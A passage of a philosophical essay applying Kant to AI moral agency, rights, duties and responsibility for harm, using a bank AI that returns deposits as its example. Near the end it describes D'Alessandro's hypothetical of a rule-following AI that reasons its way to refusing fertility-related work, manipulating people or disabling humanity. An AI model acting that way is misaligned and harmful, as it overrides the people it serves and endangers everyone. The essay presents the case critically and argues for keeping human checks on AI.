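Benossi and Bernecker also ask whether robots could be holy wills, and give two reasons for doubt. First, human beings can perceive robots but not God or angels, though Benossi and Bernecker accept that this difference may be accidental. Second, robots have conflicts of their own, as when a self-driving car has to both protect human life and optimise comfort. Many actual machines have such conflicts, but a perfectly trained AI would not, because its concern for comfort would never conflict with what morality requires.

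Their deeper objection is that robots lack autonomy. They argue that a robot's moral law ultimately comes from an "alien hand", whether programmers write it in or the robot learns it from experience.

Kant argues that if God determined our actions, a human being would be a thinking automaton (5:101). He compares this automaton to the machines of Jacques de Vaucanson, the French inventor who built a mechanical flute player. However self-conscious the automaton was, its maker would be the highest cause of its movements, so its actions would belong to the maker.

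Being moved by ideas instead of gears would not make a machine free in Kant's sense. Kant mentions Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's notion of a spiritual automaton, which is driven by representations as an ordinary machine is driven by matter, and says that this kind of freedom would be no better than a turnspit's (5:97). An AI could therefore represent the law, and do the right thing because of that representation, and still not be free. It would have to begin its action itself, which seems impossible if the machine's earlier states determine what it does.

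In Schönecker's short version of this argument, computers have no practical reason because they obey the laws of physics, and practical reason requires independence from natural causes. A quantum computer would also lack practical reason, because freedom is self-determination, not chance.

But Kant says that if we knew a person's character and circumstances well enough, we could also calculate her future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and still maintain that she is free (5:99). He thinks natural causes determine her actions only as they appear in time, while the same actions also depend on what she is in herself. Unless there is some reason to deny the AI a similar double aspect, we cannot show that it is unfree by pointing out that physics determines its behaviour. Kant thinks we ascribe freedom to ourselves because we are conscious of the moral law (5:4n), so the argument from physics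 also depends on whether the AI is conscious of it.

Developers pose less of a threat to an AI's freedom than God seems to pose to ours. God is supposed to be the source of our entire existence, whereas developers only cause some events in time through others. They adjust an AI's parameters much as parents and teachers influence a child's brain, although far more thoroughly. Kant does not think that upbringing turns people into automata, and he has no obvious reason to think that training must turn an AI into one.

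Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argues that if developers built a moral principle into an AI, a human being would have to choose the principle, which would make the choice immoral. Sanwoolu similarly says that an AI encoded with Kantian laws would be compelled to follow them, which contradicts autonomy.

Both objections could also count against a holy will. Sanwoolu includes the possibility of choosing otherwise in Kant's negative freedom, but a holy will cannot depart from the law, so God would be unfree along with the machine. A holy being did not invent the moral law either. Benossi and Bernecker accept a view of autonomy, from the Kant scholars Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, on which reason does not author the moral law but is the source of its binding force. If that is right, an AI's honesty can be its own even though the developers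 thought of it first, provided the AI makes the law valid for itself. Benossi and Bernecker say that robots seem unable to do this, but apart from the alien hand objection, they give little reason to think no robot ever could.

The objection that an AI has a maker is therefore the only one that would exclude every artificial system merely because it is artificial. But it would also exclude angels and any other finite holy beings, which Kant allows for (6:383). Anyone who raises it against AI has to show that developers take away something that God or parents do not.

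A more specific worry is that training with rewards makes an AI like Kant's puppets, the people who obey because they have God constantly in view, and whose conduct becomes mere mechanism (5:147). An AI that behaves well because it expects a good score, or suspects that someone is watching, would be in much the same position. But a reward can shape an AI without the AI hoping for it. Training uses the score to adjust the AI's parameters, and the trained system need not represent the score at all. The puppets also differ from Vaucanson's flute player because they are people with wills. They act on poor motives, but the law could still move them if God were less conspicuous.

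### The fourth deposit

The machine in the deposit example returned the money because its training had always favoured returning deposits. That description is compatible with at least four explanations, and Kant's terms apply differently to each:

| What explains the payment | What the AI is | Its relation to duty |
|---|---|---|
| A trained disposition, in which no representation of the heirs' right plays a part | An automaton without a will | None, since it does not act |
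| A fixed liking for paying heirs, on which it acts as a principle | A rational agent like the kindly man, but more reliable | Under duty, because the law does not determine its will |
| A grasp of the heirs' right that might have been mistaken or ineffective | A finite rational agent | Under duty, even if nothing ever tempts it |
| A grasp of the good that rules out every contrary maxim | A finite holy being | Subject to the moral law but above duty |

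The developers' skill, not the AI's own reason, guarantees that the AI's fixed liking agrees with the moral law, even though this liking may look like the holiness of a creature that likes obeying every moral law (5:83–84).

If the AI really is incapable of error, we can rule out the third explanation, which describes an AI that could still go wrong, but no test could establish that incapacity. The other explanations are all compatible with flawless conduct. Suppressing the AI's representation of the heirs' right and observing what happens to the payments could help distinguish the automaton from the others. It is much harder to see how to distinguish the reliable liking from the holy will. In both cases a representation of the heirs would help produce the payment, and the difference would be whether reason alone was sufficient. Kant holds that human reason cannot explain how pure reason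 can be practical even in ourselves (4:461), so he gives us no test to apply to anyone else.

We do not usually ask other people to prove that they have a will. Kant says in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A347/B405) that I can represent other thinking beings only by transferring my own self-consciousness to them. This is easy with a neighbour, because she came to be as I did and is made of the same stuff. A language model resembles me most strikingly in what it says, but it learned to say such things from human writing, so it would talk like someone with a will whether or not it had one.

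The machine belongs in the first row, given what the example tells us. Its training completely explains the payment, and nobody has yet found that the moral law plays any part in it. In that case the machine has no will, so it does not rank below the tempted woman, the kindly man and the holy being. This verdict would change if the heirs' right turned out to motivate the machine, but that alone would not make it holy. If it could be wrong about what it owed them, it would be under duty like the tempted woman, even without her temptation.

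## What an AI without duties would owe and be owed

An AI with a holy will would have no duties, and neither would an AI with no will at all, but the two would call for nearly opposite treatment. The AI with a holy will would be a person, and its makers could not simply own it. An AI with no will would be a thing, and it would make no more sense to ask what it owes anyone than to ask what a cash machine owes its customers.

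Kant distinguishes persons from things in two ways. In the *Groundwork* he calls beings without reason things, because they have only relative worth as means, and he calls rational beings persons, because their nature marks them out as ends in themselves (4:428). In 1797 he bases the distinction on responsibility instead. A person is a subject to whom we can impute actions, which means judging that he is their free author, and a thing is incapable of imputation (6:223, 6:227). So an AI without duties could rank above human beings, as a holy will, or below them, as a thing.

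### Four kinds of being

Kant sorts the beings we might have legal relations with by whether they have rights, duties, both or neither (6:241). He thinks only the relation between human beings is real. The last column of the table adds the views of AI closest to each case.

| What the being has | Kant's example | Is the relation real? | Where AI might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rights nor duties | Beings without reason | No, since they cannot bind us and we cannot bind them | An automaton, as Bojanowski and Fedotova roughly see present AI |
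| Both rights and duties | Human beings | Yes | A rational AI that could still be mistaken about what it owes |
| Duties but no rights | Serfs and slaves | No, since they would be human beings without personality | The legal status that Zilber and Zilber propose |
| Rights but no duties | God | Not in philosophy alone, since we cannot meet God in experience | An AI with a holy will |

Kant leaves the last row empty because a duty to God would be "transcendent", meaning that we cannot point to any external subject who imposes it on us. This reason would not apply to an AI, since a bank's customers, for example, could talk to its AI every day. If that AI had a holy will, we would have actual duties to it.

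The last row can also include beings that nobody would call holy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infants, pets, viruses, hurricanes and calculators among the things that have no moral duties. Yet Kant holds that children have an innate right to their parents' care (6:280). Bojanowski thinks Kant was wrong to make moral patiency, the capacity to be wronged, depend on being a moral agent, because this excluded animals. If he is right, dogs may also have rights without duties. We therefore cannot infer from an AI's lack of duties whether it has rights. Even if we knew that it had rights but no duties, we would not know whether it was above duty, like God, or below it, like an infant.

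### Above duty

In Kant's realm of ends, every rational being helps to give the laws. A *member* is also subject to those laws, while the *supreme head* gives laws and is subject to no other will (4:433–434). Kant says that duty applies equally to every member but not to the head. He adds that a being cannot claim the head's place merely through the maxims of its will, but must also be fully independent, with no needs and with powers adequate to everything it wills.

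The AI that manages accounts clearly fails these conditions. A much more powerful AI might run its own power stations and make its own chips, and so need us less, but it would still need the power stations.

Kant says that other people's ends must as far as possible become my own (4:430), so a holy AI would will a great many things that it could not bring about. An AI's powers would match its will if it wanted only to return deposits and could always return them, but a good will cannot be limited to so few ends.

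A holy AI would therefore have to be a member of the realm of ends, but Kant says that duty applies to every member. His preceding sentence suggests a solution, since it says that the necessity of acting on the moral principle is duty *if* a being's maxims do not already agree with that principle by their nature. A finite holy being's maxims do agree with it, so such a being would be a member without duties. Kant seems to have overlooked this case in 1785.

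Having no duties would not allow a holy AI to do whatever it liked. Under Kant's earlier definition, an action is permitted only if it is compatible with autonomy (4:439), which rules out keeping the deposit. In 1797 he instead calls an action permitted if it is not contrary to obligation (6:222). A holy being has no obligations, so by that definition it could keep the deposit. But Kant gives the 1797 definition while explaining imperatives, and he presumably had in mind beings who are under them.

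Even the supreme head is not exempt from the moral law. A king can exempt himself from the tax laws he writes, but Kant denies that God wrote the moral law. He allows us to picture it as the will of a supreme lawgiver who has only rights and no duties, but he argues that a law with an author would be contingent and arbitrary (6:227). He also holds that nobody, not even God, may use a human being merely as a means (5:131). An AI that claimed a right to its clients' savings because it was above duty would therefore not be holy.

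It is less clear whether the heirs would have a *right* to the money against a holy AI. Kant describes a right as a ground for putting others under obligation (6:239), and nobody can put a holy being under obligation. The money would still belong to the heirs, and keeping it would still be wrong, but they would have nothing to enforce. Kant connects strict right with the authority to compel (6:231–232), and there is no point in compelling a payment that is certain to arrive. But a court could not know that the AI was holy, so it ought to let the heirs sue.

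We would owe a holy AI a good deal in return. Kant says that parents may not destroy a child as if it were something they had made, or their property (6:281). Because they brought a person into the world without that person's consent, they must try to make the child content with its condition. The makers of a holy AI would seem to have a similar obligation, although contentment may mean little for a being without feelings. Its ends would still matter. If it were searching for lost heirs, we would have some reason to help, and the bank could not treat it merely as equipment.

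### Below duty

Bojanowski thinks that even a perfect AI has no dignity, the inner value that Kant contrasts with price, and that we may use it as a mere means. But he holds that an AI, unlike a hammer, has "direct quasi obligations" because it can reason, solve problems and change the world accordingly. Because it is not a moral patient, it has at best indirect moral rights.

A quasi obligation can plausibly be read as a requirement that people can address to an AI in a way they cannot address one to a hammer. For example, a bank can tell its AI to trace the heirs before closing an account, and the AI can work out what this involves in a case that nobody foresaw. This cannot be an obligation in Kant's sense, which is the necessity of a *free* action under a categorical imperative (6:222). It is only a quasi obligation because the AI does not recognise the requirement's authority. If the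 AI fails, the bank should correct it, but blaming it would be pointless.

Zilber and Zilber discuss a similar idea from Glebova and Perova, who call AI a "quasi-moral agent". It resembles a moral agent outwardly but not inwardly, and it is further from full agency than a child. Glebova and Perova think dealing with such a system differs enough from using a tool to count as moral communication. Zilber and Zilber consider the term compatible with Kant, but they also make a more deflationary comparison, likening developers who add restrictions to a model to a carmaker that recalls a batch of cars with a dangerous fault.

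An indirect right is a protection that rests on somebody else's claim. Kant's treatment of animals is the usual model. He thinks cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls our sympathy for people, so our duty *regarding* a dog is a duty to ourselves (6:443). Some philosophers of technology make the same argument for protecting lifelike robots, even if they have no mental lives. Whether kicking a robot makes people more callous is an empirical question. The AI that manages accounts has a simpler indirect protection, because anyone who sabotaged it would wrong the clients who depend on it.

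This sort of protection is weak, because it lapses when nobody else is affected and would let the bank delete the AI whenever a cheaper one came along. That is acceptable if Bojanowski is right that AIs are not moral patients. But if an AI could suffer, his reason for including animals would also apply to it, whether or not it had any grasp of morality.

### Duties without rights

Zilber and Zilber reach their proposal through A. T. Wright, who wants developers to build "rightful machines" on law instead of ethics. Wright argues that ethical duties are mostly positive and leave a lot to personal preference, while legal duties are mostly prohibitions with clear limits. If a driver cannot avoid killing someone, the legal duty to drive safely requires him to kill as few people as he can. But he may not push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, because the man has a legal right not to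 be forced to die for others, whereas saving the others is only an ethical duty.

Zilber and Zilber object that "safe driving" is not much clearer than ethical terms. Developers would have to teach it by example, and countries disagree even about the right to life. Zilber and Zilber also point out that Wright says nothing about the machines' legal status.

For Kant, having a right includes being authorised to compel others. Zilber and Zilber infer that if robots had rights, people would have to give up some of their own freedom for the sake of the robots' views and needs. They think robots have no views or needs, so they propose giving them the status of serfs or slaves, who have duties but no rights. People could then compel robots without fear of being compelled in return.

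But Kant mentions this status to say that nobody can be in that relation to us. As Zilber and Zilber acknowledge, he allows the law to reduce someone to a tool of another's will only by a court's judgment. He has in mind a criminal, who has forfeited his standing by his own act (6:330). In his discussion of war, he rejects hereditary slavery because a child cannot inherit its parents' guilt (6:349). An AI held in bondage from the day it was made would be more like the slave's child than the criminal.

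Zilber and Zilber could reply that an AI is not a person, so the status does not degrade anyone. This is a fair answer, but it undermines the other half of their proposal. If an AI is not a person, it cannot have duties in Kant's sense either, and they themselves doubt that it can even act lawfully. Its "duties" would then be requirements that its owner has to make it meet, just as whoever runs a building has a duty to make the lift stop level with the floor. But if an AI could have duties, it would be a person, and making it a serf would wrong it.

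The status might still be useful as a legal fiction, as long as nobody forgets who actually holds the duties. Fedotova argues that AI cannot act morally but can conform to juridical law, because it carries a human being's "quasi-will". She concludes that its creators should base it on law that prioritizes human freedom and rights. If an AI's will is borrowed from a person, that person can be asked about what it does, which makes it easier to remember who holds the duties.

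### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the bank's AI pays a dead woman's savings to a stranger with the same name as her son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that trying to make AI itself "ethical" may lead us to believe we can offload our responsibilities onto it. It lists designers, testers, users, funders, policymakers and regulators among those who keep their duties, along with people who benefit from AI or are harmed by it.

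Several of them may have failed here. The designer may have known that the system matched people by name alone. The testers may have tried only unusual surnames, and a manager may have removed the final human check to save money. For Kant, an unintentional breach of duty that can still be imputed to the agent is a fault, and a breach that the agent knows is a breach is a crime (6:223–224). The testers' carelessness would be a fault, while the manager's decision might be a crime in this sense. Kant also holds that the bad consequences of a wrongful action can be imputed to the person who did it (6:228), so none of them can excuse themselves by saying that the AI made the payment.

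Sometimes nobody is at fault for a loss, but somebody still has to bear it. Kant considers a man who borrows a cloak in a rainstorm and has it stolen in another house (6:298–300). By ordinary reasoning, the borrower should bear the loss. Kant thinks a court must leave it with the owner unless the two agreed otherwise, because the court can rely only on what is certain, not on guesses about what they intended. The parallel with AI is loose, because the cloak harmed no one, but it suggests that a bank and its AI supplier should agree in advance on who will pay for accidents, since a judge may not divide the loss as either of them thinks fair.

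An AI with a holy will could make the same mistaken payment, because holiness does not include knowing which John Smith is the son. It would be the author of the payment but not to blame for it, and we would again have to ask who gave it such poor records. An automaton is not to blame either, because it is not the author of anything. Only a fallible rational AI could share the blame, and it would also have rights against us.

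### What good conduct does not tell the makers

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that makers would not meet their responsibility just by producing an AI whose conduct is morally flawless. Deontological theories, of which Kant's is the best known, require or forbid some kinds of action for reasons other than their consequences. They look like a promising basis for safe AI because many of them contain strong rules against doing harm.

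D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned if it can evaluate nearly any action it might take by plausibly moral rules, and if those rules largely guide what it does. An AI is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. Neither property guarantees the other. A dishonest and abusive chatbot may be safe if only a few researchers can talk to it and they know not to take its insults seriously. An AI that maximises expected welfare may sacrifice many human test subjects while following its moral theory perfectly.

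Rules against harm can also lead somewhere dangerous. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. D'Alessandro shows how an AI could reason from this principle:

1. Anyone who has a child brings about a life that will contain suffering as well as enjoyment.
2. To bring about someone's suffering is to harm them, and to bring about their enjoyment is to benefit them.
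3. It is wrong to do harm unless the benefits far outweigh it.
4. The benefits that a child can expect from being born do not far outweigh the harms.
5. It is therefore wrong to have children.

An AI that accepted this conclusion might refuse to help anyone have children. But if it wanted to minimise the wrongs it would itself commit, and expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, it might decide to disable humanity first. A more scrupulous AI might only try to persuade us to stop having children, though it might be very persuasive.

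Such an AI could have an excellent record at the bank, returning every deposit, telling the truth and taking great care not to hurt anyone. Its developers might not notice anything odd until someone asked it to arrange a loan for a fertility clinic.

D'Alessandro argues that nobody has found an uncontroversial way to combine absolute prohibitions, such as "never kill people", with risk. This is a problem for the proposal to give an AI a few such prohibitions and let it follow its moral rules within them. Almost every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that avoided every such chance could do almost nothing. If the developers instead forbid only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold, they still have to tell the AI how to choose between two forbidden actions. For example, an AI that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should not treat them as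 equally forbidden.

A Kantian may object that a holy being would never reason like this. It would follow the true moral law, not a popular theory, and could not treat humanity as an obstacle to remove. This is right, but D'Alessandro's argument is about what an AI's makers can know, not about holy beings. Their confidence that an AI is morally aligned cannot exceed their confidence that four things are all true: the rules are correct, the training instilled them reliably, the AI applies them correctly, and it approximates them well where it cannot apply them directly. If the makers are 95% sure of each, and the four are independent, they should be about 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

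Kant's own ethics may not be safe in every case either. In a late essay he argues that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house, if you cannot avoid answering (8:427). If he is right, a holy AI would tell the murderer the truth. Korsgaard suggests that Kantians could allow the lie by adopting special principles for situations in which behaving well "would make you a tool of evil". D'Alessandro points out that an AI opposed to procreation could use the same principles against us, because it might regard our plans to have more children as evil.

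D'Alessandro would put safety ahead of moral alignment when the two conflict and the stakes are catastrophic. One of his reasons is that what is morally best may not be best all things considered, which no Kantian can accept. He also argues that we can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction, which Kantians have no reason to reject. This second argument supports keeping human checks on an AI even after it has made a million correct payments.

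An AI that really was holy would have no reason to complain about these checks, though they might seem insulting to it. It would know that nobody else can see its maxims and that a less honest AI could have the same record. It could hardly will that everyone hand over other people's savings on such evidence.
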